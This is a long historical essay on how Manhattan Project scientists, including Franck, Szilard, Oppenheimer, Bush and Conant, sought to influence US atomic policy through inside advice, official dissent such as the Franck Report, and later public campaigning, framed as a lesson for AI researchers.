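# How the atomic scientists dealt with the defense establishment after 1945, and what AI researchers can learn from it

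## The Manhattan Project scientists and the officials they had to persuade

The Manhattan Project was the United States program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army ran it from 1942 until the end of 1946. It cost more than $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. From 1944 on, some of its scientists tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. They argued first over its use against Japan, then over who should control it at home and abroad, and later over the hydrogen bomb and nuclear testing. Most of the officials they had to persuade belonged to the defense establishment: the War and Navy Departments, the Project's own Army command and, from 1947, the unified military department and the committees that advised it.

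In *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, published in The Atlantic, University of Chicago political scientist John Mark Hansen presents the Manhattan Project scientists as an example for AI developers. He argues that people who create a revolutionary technology have both the expertise and the duty to help society deal with its dangers. The scientists' value as an example depends partly on what their efforts achieved, and the way the Project worked limited what they could try.

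### Who ran the Project

Physicists got the government to start work on uranium. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. For the next two and a half years, research administrators ran the work, chief among them Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. The Army joined because the project needed someone to build factories. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official Department of Energy history (Gosling 2010), scientists dominated the effort until mid-1942 and played a supporting role after that.

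On 17 September 1942 the Army put Colonel Leslie Groves in charge of the project, and six days later it made him a general. Groves was an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, and he wanted a bomb in time to use it in the war. A Military Policy Committee supervised him, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and a small Top Policy Group that advised the President ranked above the committee. Bush had helped to design this structure and hoped it would bring scientists closer to the decisions. It did so for Bush and Conant, who could write to Stimson directly, but an ordinary physicist answered to a laboratory director, who answered to Groves.

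### Compartmentalization

The Project's main security rule was compartmentalization, which meant that each person learned only what their job required. The Army inherited this rule. In 1939, refugee physicists around Szilard had asked their colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who later built the first reactor, opposed the secrecy. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the first published account of the Project, credits the same small group around Szilard with the early push for government money. By mid-1940 the government's research committee had made compartmentalization a formal rule, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Groves then centralized its enforcement. The Project acquired its own counterintelligence detachment and eleven branch intelligence offices from New York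 to Pasadena, and early in 1944 its security division moved into the office of the Manhattan District's day-to-day head.

A secrecy rule meant to keep information from Germany also hindered scientists from discussing policy with each other. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that the Army ordered younger scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory who wanted to discuss the bomb's future to meet only in twos and threes. They held seminars anyway, but one of them, John Simpson, later recalled that he had not known that Szilard and other senior people in the same laboratory were already working on the same questions.

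The rule also hid facts that mattered to people's reasons for joining. Many had joined because they feared a German bomb. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first weapon and leaned towards a concentration of the Japanese fleet, partly because it thought the Japanese would learn less from a dud than the Germans would. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson in a memorandum that the expected target had always been Japan. Yet David Hawkins, a former assistant to the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told Makhijani decades later that the scientists knew nothing of the 1943 discussion, and another veteran remembered expecting Germany to be the target until it surrendered. Memories that old are weak evidence of what any one person thought, but they fit with how the Project handled information.

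### Why Chicago had time to debate

The Metallurgical Laboratory achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942, worked out the chemistry of plutonium and designed reactors to produce it. Groves chose the chemical company DuPont to build and run the production plants, which disappointed the laboratory's staff in Chicago. The first full-scale reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up in September 1944. By then the laboratory had solved most of its big problems, and people there began to talk about what came next.

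By contrast, Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, was still hurrying to build a bomb in 1945. Its first plutonium arrived on 2 February, and it tested a bomb less than six months later. Byers finds that few people there asked whether to continue once Germany's defeat was near. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the laboratory, said long afterwards that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

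Hansen points to the Chicago scientists' backgrounds to explain what they chose to do with their spare time. Several were refugees from Europe. James Franck, a physicist by training and the senior chemist among the critics, had served in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas in the First World War, and he deeply regretted it. The laboratory's director, the physicist Arthur Compton, disagreed with the critics.

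### The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel

In early May 1945, less than a month after Truman took office, Stimson set up a committee to advise on the bomb and on what should follow the war. It was called the Interim Committee because it was meant to serve only until Congress could create a permanent body. Stimson chaired it, and an assistant, George Harrison, was his alternate. The other members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton (president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Arthur's brother), Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and became Secretary of State that summer. Groves was not a member but attended several meetings.

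Four project leaders formed the committee's Scientific Panel:

- J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of Los Alamos
- Enrico Fermi
- Ernest Lawrence, head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley
- Arthur Compton

The Panel reported to the Interim Committee, the committee to Stimson, and Stimson to the President. The Panel was also supposed to pass on views from the laboratories. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), Panel members could tell their colleagues that the committee existed and that the Panel had complete freedom to present its views to it.

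Accounts differ on how much this committee could still decide. Its written remit covered wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation, but not whether to drop the bomb. On 1 June it nonetheless agreed, on Byrnes's motion, to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Byers cites historians who think Truman made the decision with Byrnes later that day. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes how historians disagree. Martin Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz hold that Truman made a real choice, while Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the bomb would and should be used. Arthur Compton thought its use had been a foregone conclusion from the start. Groves went further and wrote that the committee existed "not so much to obtain its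 advice" as to show the world that the War Department had not decided alone. The record gives Groves some support on the bomb's use, but the committee did real work on postwar law, going through a draft bill point by point in July.

The Panel also communicated poorly with the scientists below it. Arthur Compton briefed the Chicago staff on 2 June. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, he reported the committee's conclusions, but Byers thinks he left out the advice to use the bomb at once. If Byers is right, the Chicago scientists went on to argue against a recommendation without knowing that the committee had already made it. They also differed from the Panel over scientists' standing in such matters. The Franck Report, completed by Franck and six Chicago colleagues on 11 June, urged a demonstration before any attack on a city and declared that the dangers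 compelled scientists to take "a more active stand". Five days later, the Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) endorsed direct military use and disclaimed any "special competence" in the political and military problems of the bomb.

### Three courses of action

A scientist who wanted to change policy had three main ways to go about it.

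Working inside government meant seeking influence through official posts, advisory committees and private access to decision-makers. It let scientists join policy discussions, but only as long as someone in authority wanted them there.

Dissent through channels meant sending objections to officials in classified memoranda or petitions, without going public. Anyone in the Project could do this, but their superiors decided how far up a document went.

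Secrecy kept the scientists from campaigning publicly through the press, voters, civic groups and Congress until 6 August 1945, when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima and most Americans first heard of the Project. Time's *Heads Up* reported that the Atomic Scientists of Chicago were still under Army security rules when they issued a public statement that autumn.

A few people considered other routes. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left. Einstein suggested to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr that the two of them inform leading scientists in other countries, but Bohr refused to break wartime security.

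Szilard used all three courses within about a year. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt on the long-term danger of atomic weapons, including bombs that an enemy might smuggle into American cities by truck, and had Einstein write to request an appointment. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened. Szilard then tried Truman, whose staff referred him to Byrnes. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that American possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". After these private approaches failed, Szilard helped to write the Franck Report in June and circulated a petition in July. After the war he campaigned publicly for civilian control.

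Oppenheimer mostly worked inside the government, which from the beginning tolerated him but did not fully trust him. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that he might still have Communist ties and suggested replacing him or watching him closely. The officer expected Oppenheimer to cooperate to protect "his own future and reputation". Groves ordered his clearance in July because he thought the Project could not do without him. Oppenheimer signed the Panel's endorsement of military use in June 1945, but on 17 August the same four men told Stimson, in their *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (1945), that the nation's safety could not rest mainly on its scientific or technical prowess and that the answer was to make future wars impossible. Here his advice from inside began to turn into dissent through official channels. He later chaired the General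 Advisory Committee, the panel of outside scientists that advised the new Atomic Energy Commission, and State Department records from 1952 show that he worked on a disarmament panel. He also publicly expressed concern about the hydrogen bomb and the arms race. In December 1953 Kenneth Nichols, Groves's wartime deputy, wrote to challenge his fitness to remain a government consultant, and Oppenheimer (1954), in *Oppenheimer Replies*, had to defend his whole career.

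### What the scientists wanted

Four separate goals were at stake:

- how the United States used the bomb in the war
- who controlled atomic energy at home, and in particular whether soldiers or civilians did
- international control, which meant placing dangerous atomic activities under an international authority instead of national governments
- freedom of research, including the freedom to publish

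People who agreed on one question about the bomb often disagreed on another. In September 1944, Bush and Conant warned Stimson that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and that only international agreements could prevent an arms race. The critics among the Chicago scientists thought much the same. But Bush and Conant also sat on the Interim Committee, which recommended using the bomb without warning. Minutes of the Interim Committee (1945) shows that on 19 July they agreed with the critics again, this time about the draft bill for a future atomic commission. The bill gave military officers four of the nine seats, while Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Conant also worried about the commission's sweeping powers over university research. In October both nevertheless testified for the War Department's proposal, the May-Johnson bill, which many scientists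 at Chicago and at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee opposed because they thought it would amount to military control.

The Panel had mixed success too. Its June report asked the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite their ideas on cooperation. The government took the Panel's advice on military use, but Truman only hinted at the bomb to Stalin, at the Potsdam conference in July. Results were also mixed after the war. By January 1947 a civilian commission ran the American program, but the American plan for international control had almost no chance of being adopted.

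### Chronology, 1944 to 1963

- September 1944: Roosevelt and Churchill reject Bohr's proposal for openness with other nations, including the Soviet Union.
- 30 September 1944: Bush and Conant urge international agreements on Stimson.
- Second half of 1944: Chicago scientists prepare the "Prospectus on Nucleonics", which calls for an international organization to prevent nuclear conflict.
- 12 April 1945: Roosevelt dies and Truman becomes President.
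- 9 May 1945: The Interim Committee holds its first meeting.
- 1 June 1945: The committee recommends using the bomb on Japan without warning.
- 11 June 1945: Franck and his colleagues complete the Franck Report.
- 16 June 1945: The Scientific Panel endorses direct military use.
- 16 July 1945: Los Alamos tests the first atomic bomb in New Mexico.
- 17 July 1945: Szilard dates the final version of his petition to the President.
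- 6 and 9 August 1945: The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- 3 October 1945: The May-Johnson bill enters Congress.
- Late 1945: Scientists' associations at the project sites form the Federation of Atomic Scientists.
- 20 December 1945: Senator Brien McMahon introduces a rival bill.
- 14 June 1946: Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control to the United Nations.
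- 1 August 1946: Truman signs the McMahon bill as the Atomic Energy Act.
- End of December 1946: The Soviet Union abstains in the vote on the Baruch plan.
- 1 January 1947: The Atomic Energy Commission takes over from the Army.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- 30 October 1949: The General Advisory Committee advises against a crash program for the hydrogen bomb.
- 31 January 1950: Truman directs the Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb.
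- 1 November 1952: The United States tests its first full-scale thermonuclear device.
- 1 March 1954: Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickens islanders and a Japanese fishing crew.
- 29 June 1954: The Commission decides against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance.
- July 1957: Scientists from East and West hold the first Pugwash conference on nuclear dangers.
- July and August 1958: Experts from both blocs meet in Geneva on how to detect nuclear tests.
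- 5 August 1963: The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

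## The case for advising from inside government

Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Conant and Bush never published a joint defense of working inside. Their reasons turn up in letters, committee minutes, testimony and memoirs, and they did not agree with each other about everything. Still, most of what they did in 1945 makes sense on four premises:

- Officials would decide what to do with the bomb with or without scientists.
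- The decisions depended on secret facts, which people could discuss properly only inside the government.
- Scientists who had served well had earned officials' trust, and that trust would get them a hearing on larger questions.
- Scientists had no special authority in politics, so they should inform the people who did and not try to overrule them.

Someone who believes in advising from inside government will serve on its committees, give honest technical advice, raise the larger questions in private, and accept a decision that goes against their advice. The main peacetime test of this approach came in the autumn of 1945, when the War Department asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill.

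### What the insiders believed

Secrecy strongly influenced Oppenheimer's judgment even before the war ended. *Letters and Recollections* (Oppenheimer 1980), a collection of his correspondence, describes two discussions at Los Alamos that he discouraged. The physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting on the "impact of the gadget", probably in the spring of 1944, but gave way when Oppenheimer pleaded that people should concentrate on finishing the bomb. In March 1945 some forty-five people met to talk about the social effects of atomic energy. Oppenheimer let them know that he thought scientists could not accomplish much under security rules, and they disbanded until secrecy was lifted.

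Oppenheimer had thought about the same questions and discussed them at length with Bohr, and he could take them to people with power. On 31 May 1945 he told the Interim Committee that the United States would greatly strengthen its moral position by offering to exchange information before it used the bomb. Nobody at the disbanded meetings could have said that to the Secretary of War. After the war he still preferred direct access to open advocacy, because he thought a rational nuclear policy had to rest on technical information. His editors write that the role was also "gratifying to self-esteem".

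Arthur Compton had fewer disagreements to put aside, since he largely shared the government's aims. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he praised Groves as a model patriot. Groves had told him that the welfare of mankind came before that of the United States, but had challenged him to name any agency that could do more for mankind than the country could. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers 2002) quotes the passage, along with a 1946 essay in which Compton proposed a world police force equipped with atomic bombs, to be set up quickly while the American monopoly lasted.

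The four members of the Scientific Panel had written in June that "as scientific men" they had "no proprietary rights" in political questions. They wrote this in the same advice that endorsed military use of the bomb, reprinted as *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Oppenheimer said much the same to about five hundred people at Los Alamos on 2 November. He told them that he didn't know much about practical politics, that there were wise and foolish people outside science as well as in it, and that he had met many people in government, Stimson in particular, who understood the problem.

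### Why Bush and Conant helped to write the bill

According to EBSCO's account of the legislation, Bush's office prepared the plans for the War Department's bill, and two of the department's lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, then changed them in important ways. Bush and Conant had a chance to reverse those changes on 19 July 1945, when the Interim Committee reviewed the lawyers' draft. They objected to the military seats on the commission, and they also wanted to protect university science.

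Bush had just proposed a federal foundation to pay for basic research, and a senator was introducing a bill for it that same day. Bush warned that an atomic commission with its own research empire would conflict directly with that plan. He wanted the law to declare that the commission would normally rely on universities for basic research, and to permit publication of anything that did not endanger national security. Conant asked for a threshold below which university laboratories could work freely, and Karl Compton suggested defining it by the energy an experiment released. The committee broadly agreed with them on all of this, but not on the military seats. Royall, a lawyer and brigadier general, argued that Congress would act faster if the commission had strong military representation.

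So helping to write the bill did get them something, at least on paper, before any outsider knew that a bill existed. They did not get a purely civilian commission, but by October they were defending the result. According to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, they and Groves told the House that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy. Bush's reasoning was partly about other countries. In testimony quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, he said he understood the urge to prevent wars, but this was a "nationalistic world" in which every people would try to catch up, and "the present state of world affairs demands a strong United States."

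That makes it hard to see Bush as a reluctant front man. He had wanted a different bill in July, but he believed in the central idea of the one he got. Royall's argument about speed may have helped him accept the rest.

### Why Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence accepted it

Three of the Panel's members, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly. Von Hippel (2024) writes in *Not just Oppenheimer* that the letter caused a temporary split between senior and younger scientists. Oppenheimer's motives are the best documented of the three, and he had doubts from the start. Time's *Terribly More Terrible* called his support halfhearted and reported that he warned Congress that total control should not become the "pattern for the future". He also told the legislators that physics depended on scientists' gossip.

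Oppenheimer gave his reasons in *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols* (1954), his answer to the charges that ended his government career. He wrote that Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor as Secretary of War, had asked him to testify, and that he had endorsed the bill as "an interim means" of moving "without delay" from the Army's wartime administration to a peacetime one. He was defending his record more than eight years after the event, but his account fits what he wrote at the time. At the end of August 1945 he told Lawrence that the problems of the future were already pressing at Los Alamos. The staff would wait a while and help with any reasonable plan, but in the end they needed a national policy "intelligible in its broad outlines to the men who are doing the work".

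In return for quick passage, he expected the laboratories to get a permanent owner and their staff to learn what they were working for. He seems to have counted on improving the arrangement later. He took the same view of international agreements. On 2 November he recommended proposals that everyone would understand to be temporary and would reconsider within a year or two, so as not to force changes on people who were not ready. He said he had only recently come to appreciate Lincoln's wisdom in putting the Union ahead of abolishing slavery.

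Others shared his view that passing a flawed law soon was better than waiting for a good one. An open letter of 8 November, printed in the California Institute of Technology's magazine, *Engineering and Science Monthly* (1945), conceded that the bill might need "substantial modification" but urged prompt action anyway.

Younger colleagues saw little reason to hurry. Garisto, in a history for the American Physical Society, describes the Manhattan Project's scientists as "aghast" at the bill's secrecy rules and penalties. Von Hippel explains that they feared military secrecy even for academic research. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Metallurgical Laboratory, told the House Military Affairs Committee that such a law would keep young people out of the field. The committee had made things worse by at first allowing only one day of hearings, which Szilard, the chemist Harold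 Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum.

Oppenheimer spent the week of 17 October in Washington trying to reconcile the two sides. He testified before both houses of Congress, tried to win the dissenters over to the bill, and worked with the War Department on amendments to placate them. His editors judge that he did not fully succeed in either effort.

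### The Los Alamos statement

A smaller episode in September shows the risks of advising from inside government more clearly. The new Association of Los Alamos Scientists had written a statement on atomic policy for the press. Its organizers reached more than three hundred civilian scientists, and only three declined to sign. Truman had forbidden disclosures about the bomb without his approval, so the association asked Oppenheimer to get the statement cleared.

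Oppenheimer was open to publicity in principle. On 9 August he told his division leaders in a memorandum that a news agency's request for comment might be a chance to present their views "somewhat more widely than has been possible" (Oppenheimer, 1945). When he forwarded the statement to Harrison, Stimson's assistant, on 9 September, he said that he agreed with it and favored freer public discussion, but that there might be "circumstances unknown to me" that would make publication embarrassing for the government or harmful to its efforts for peace.

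Officials showed the statement to the Cabinet, which made it a state paper that the association could no longer publish. Its chairman sent Oppenheimer angry letters and teletype messages, and Oppenheimer replied that people in a position to influence policy fully shared the association's views. Meanwhile, the Oak Ridge scientists leaked their own statement to the New York Herald Tribune, and the Chicago group released one right after Truman's message to Congress on 3 October. The Sunday New York Times finally ran a revised Los Alamos statement on its front page on 14 October.

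Going through Harrison put the statement in front of the Cabinet, which a newspaper could not have guaranteed. But there is little evidence that the Cabinet did anything differently as a result, and the scientists lost a month while others shaped the debate. Oppenheimer's editors think he misjudged who held power. He had come to trust the judgment of Harrison and Stimson, who was about to retire, and he did not see how quickly officials who favored a harder line toward the Soviet Union were displacing them.

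Oppenheimer had already had one warning. In August he took the Panel's letter to Washington. It said that American safety depended on making future wars impossible. Harrison passed it to Byrnes, who sent back word that the present international situation left no alternative to pushing the bomb program "full steam ahead". Oppenheimer reported this to Lawrence with "a profound grief, and a profound perplexity" about what to do next.

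### The meeting with Truman

The case for working inside government depends on the kind of access Oppenheimer got on 25 October 1945, when he met privately with President Truman to discuss international regulation. In *Blood on Our Hands* (Contingent Magazine, 2023), historian Bill Black compares seven accounts of the meeting. Truman did not record his conversations, and his appointment calendar lists only Oppenheimer and Patterson. Most of the famous lines come from people who were not there.

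By the usual account, Truman asked Oppenheimer when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he did not know, and Truman answered his own question, "Never." If Truman did say that, it is evidence against the idea that good advice reaches the president, because Bush and Conant had warned Stimson thirteen months earlier that the American lead would be short.

Oppenheimer then said something about blood on hands. The two earliest versions are Truman's. In May 1946 he wrote to Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, about a "cry baby" scientist who had sat in Truman's office wringing his hands and saying there was blood on them. In December he told the new Atomic Energy Commission the same story, and its chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote it down that night. In this version, Truman had told Oppenheimer that the blood was on Truman's own hands and "to let me worry about that". The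 best-known line, in which Truman orders that Oppenheimer never come back, comes from a 1969 account by Acheson, who claimed to have been in the room but almost certainly was not.

A gentler version appears in a 1968 biography by Nuel Pharr Davis, who had interviewed Oppenheimer. In it, Oppenheimer says "we have blood on our hands", and Truman tells him not to mind, and that it will all come out in the wash. In Contingent Magazine's reconstruction, Truman was probably taken aback at the time and grew angrier as he retold the story. Black also doubts that Truman ever offered Oppenheimer a handkerchief.

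Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" in a memorandum forwarding a letter in which Oppenheimer opposed a planned atomic test against warships. Oppenheimer's arguments were mostly practical. He wrote that any ship struck by an atomic bomb would obviously sink, and that laboratory experiments would show more about radiation for much less money. The test went ahead at Bikini Atoll in July, but at the end of the year Truman appointed Oppenheimer to the General Advisory Committee. Truman's dislike of Oppenheimer did not stop him from using him as an adviser, though it probably made it harder for Oppenheimer to get a hearing on larger questions.

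### How the premises held up

During the war, officials could decide without scientists. By October 1945 they no longer could, because the War Department needed Congress to pass a law. Patterson probably would not have asked Oppenheimer to testify if the outcome had been settled. The senior scientists had some bargaining power because their endorsement was useful to the War Department. Oppenheimer did seek amendments, but only after he had given his support.

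The argument from secrecy also lost much of its force after August, when the Army let Henry Smyth publish his technical account of the Project. People could debate who should run atomic research, and how much of it should be secret, without knowing how to build a bomb. Oppenheimer himself told the Los Alamos audience that the issues were "quite simple and quite deep". He also explained that he could not say what particular officials thought, because they had confided in him. An adviser bound by such confidences can't easily tell colleagues whether their trust in him is justified.

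The best evidence that trust could get scientists a hearing comes from early 1946, when Oppenheimer joined a State Department board of consultants and became a main contributor to the report behind the American proposal for international control. Bohr's ideas reached American policy through him less than two years after Churchill had angrily turned Bohr away. But this kind of trust depended on the particular people involved, and it counted for much less with Byrnes and Truman than with Stimson.

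The insiders did not consistently apply the principle that scientists lack political authority. The Panel disclaimed special competence in military and political problems in the same document in which it found "no acceptable alternative" to military use, which was a military and political judgment. In his letter about the Bikini test, Oppenheimer said he was not competent to assess the worry that a purely military test was inappropriate while the government was seeking to eliminate atomic weapons, but by mentioning the worry he made sure Truman heard of it. Scientists who disclaim political competence can also end up letting others word the questions they answer. Von Hippel points out that the Interim Committee asked the Panel only about forcing a Japanese surrender, and ignored what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack. Oppenheimer seems to have recognized a similar problem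 by November, when he warned his colleagues that officials often put questions in a form that makes it very hard to give an answer "which is not misleading".

### Did they lend their names to decisions already made?

Groves thought the Interim Committee was largely for show, and critics could say the same of the testimony for the May-Johnson bill. The insiders had several replies.

The advisers could say in their defense that they had changed the bill before anyone else saw it. The July minutes show this for university research and publication, though the scientists who read the October version still found its secrecy provisions intolerable. The advisers could also say that they had openly endorsed the bill only as a stopgap. That is true of Oppenheimer, but a congressman counting eminent supporters could still count him, and nobody could promise that Congress would return to the subject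 in a year or two.

Their point about delay was stronger than the younger scientists acknowledged. The Army kept running the program until 1 January 1947, fifteen months after the May-Johnson bill was introduced. Oppenheimer recalled that Los Alamos was "inevitably handicapped" while it waited for legislation. Whether avoiding that delay would have justified passing the bill depends on how much harm the bill would have done, and the two sides disagreed about that.

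The charge is partly misdirected when applied to Bush and Arthur Compton. They already believed that the United States should be strong and the government firmly in control, so even if they were wrong, they were giving their own opinion and weren't being used. Oppenheimer is the harder case, because he publicly supported a bill about which he had real misgivings.

During that week in Washington, he and Compton also made sure that Patterson publicly told scientists that, with due regard to security, it was "proper for them as citizens to join actively in public consideration" of what the bomb meant. Many of the scientists then in Washington were there to oppose Patterson's bill.

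## The Franck Report and dissent through official channels

Some scientists spent the summer of 1945 objecting in secret, before Patterson told them in October that they could take part in public discussion of the bomb. The Chicago scientists sent two main objections through official channels. Franck's committee sent a strategic argument to Stimson in June, and Szilard addressed a moral one to Truman in July.

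Franck and his colleagues knew that officials might question their right to comment, and they conceded in the Franck Report that they could not speak with authority on national or international policy. But for five years they had been among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger to the country, and they thought this obliged them to warn the officials in charge.

### The argument of the report

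The committee had seven members: Franck, Szilard, the chemists Eugene Rabinowitch and Glenn Seaborg, the physicists Donald Hughes and Joyce Stearns, and the physician James Nickson. Rabinowitch wrote the draft. He later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on Japan, the part most people now remember.

Before discussing Japan in its report, the committee asked whether the United States could protect itself without any international agreement, and considered three ways of doing so.

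- **Secrecy.** The basic physics was not secret. British scientists knew almost everything except some engineering processes, French physicists could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the essentials in 1940. After the war the Project's own staff would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. Secrecy might buy a few years.
- **A uranium monopoly.** Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but not the old mines in Czechoslovakia. The committee thought it very unlikely that the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, had no large reserves of its own.
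- **Industrial superiority.** American factories could make more and better bombs than anyone else's, but this would not prevent a surprise attack. An enemy could hide bombs in American cities and set them off together. A country that felt outgunned, and suspected American intentions, might be all the more tempted to strike first.

The only other protection the committee could think of was to break up the big cities and scatter industry across the country. It admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, and that governments with unlimited power over where people live would find it easier.

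So the United States needed an agreement. The committee thought that every great power would want one, because all of them would dread losing their cities, and that only mutual distrust stood in the way. Its advice on Japan depended on this premise, because distrust made it very important how the United States first revealed the bomb. A country that had secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and used it without warning would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled in large quantities but not used. Polls suggested that the public would disapprove of using gas even to shorten the war in the Pacific.

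The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. Afterwards, if the allies and the American public approved, the United States could give Japan an ultimatum to surrender, or at least to evacuate a certain region, and then use the bomb against it.

The Franck Report also made its case to readers who thought international agreement was hopeless. On their view, the arms race would begin when the world learned that the bomb worked, so the United States should delay that moment. The country would soon learn how to turn common isotopes of uranium and thorium into bomb material, which could provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the report argued, rivals should have to guess whether the bomb worked.

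The committee acknowledged that this second argument counts against a demonstration as much as against an attack. It also listed reasons why waiting might backfire: the public might not pay for a program it had never seen work, enough information might leak to start an arms race anyway, and other nations might come to distrust a country that kept developing the weapon in secret.

The two arguments are cleverer together than either is alone, because they give both optimists and pessimists about agreement a reason not to bomb Japan without warning. But the optimist would then show the bomb to the world, while the pessimist would hide it, so an official who was unsure whether agreement was likely would not have known which to do. The pessimist's argument also relies on keeping a large secret for five years, though the committee had just explained why such secrets leak.

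The Franck Report appeals mostly to American self-interest. The committee wrote of "wholesale destruction of civilian life", but it offered the argument for delay "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". It also insisted that any agreement would need real inspection. Inspectors might ration uranium ore or track every pound mined, and the other parties should treat any obstruction of inspections as a repudiation of the agreement.

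### How the forecasts turned out

The committee predicted that the nuclear arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. It estimated that other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima.

That is very good for a forecast made before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb. The committee may have been lucky, because it had not allowed for the Soviet spies inside the Project, who saved their country some time. The longer forecast is harder to judge. The Soviet Union tested thermonuclear weapons in 1953 and 1955, within the period the committee gave for drawing even with the United States, but the American stockpile was still many times larger.

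The committee's predictions about the bomb itself were much less accurate. It expected that in ten years a bomb might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. Burr gives about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb and 21,000 for the Nagasaki bomb, so a weapon of the size the committee expected in 1955 was used about eight weeks after the report. Compartmentalization is a likely explanation, since Los Alamos, not Chicago, designed the weapons. The mistake affected the committee's argument, which cited the low efficiency and small size of the first bombs as a reason to doubt that they would make Japan surrender.

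### What happened to it in Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to present it to Stimson. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and he had to give it to one of Stimson's assistants instead.

Arthur Compton attached a covering note to the report. According to Byers, Compton told Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider the report and reply within days, and complained that Franck's committee had left out two considerations in favor of using the bomb. Byers thinks Compton meant to weaken the report's effect. The complaint was unfair on at least one count, because Franck's committee had mentioned the saving of American lives and argued that the loss of trust abroad might outweigh it.

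The Chicago scientists understood that the Panel would be their main route to Stimson, and some of them tried to change its membership. On 11 June, the date of the report, Franck, Szilard and seventeen colleagues signed a letter asking Stimson to consider adding Harold Urey, but the Panel stayed at four members. They made the case on technical grounds, citing Urey's work on separating isotopes, but he had also gone with Szilard to lobby Byrnes a couple of weeks earlier. A copy of the letter survives in Szilard's file at the UC San Diego Library.

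The Panel replied to the sixteen-page Franck Report on 16 June with a two-page report. Compton and his colleagues reported that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others wanted immediate military use because they thought it would save American lives and improve international prospects. This second group cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one particular weapon, and the Panel felt closer to their view. The Panel could propose no technical demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war".

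Franck's committee wanted a demonstration in order to make a later agreement possible. It had never claimed that one would end the war, and it had left room for an ultimatum and an attack afterwards. The Panel wrote nothing about that sequence or the argument for delay, though it may have had good answers to both.

On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the Panel. According to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the committee again advised using the bomb early and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings. The Panel had asked for other powers to be consulted first, but the committee suggested only that Truman mention a new kind of weapon at Potsdam in July. On 3 July Stimson went a little further, advising Truman to tell Stalin that the bomb could become a force for peace under proper agreements.

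### The censored release

The public could not read the Franck Report until the spring of 1946. Rabinowitch had by then helped found the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine for the scientists' movement. In January 1946 he asked the Army to declassify the report, as part of the campaign for civilian control. The officer who passed on the request correctly guessed that the scientists wanted to show they had recognized the political problems before the bombs fell.

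The Army agreed, with eight changes, which Wellerstein (2012) describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. Some of the changes protected technical interests. The censor removed references to thorium, which Groves had been trying to buy up around the world, and changed "a million times more destructive" to a thousand times, probably to avoid hinting at the hydrogen bomb.

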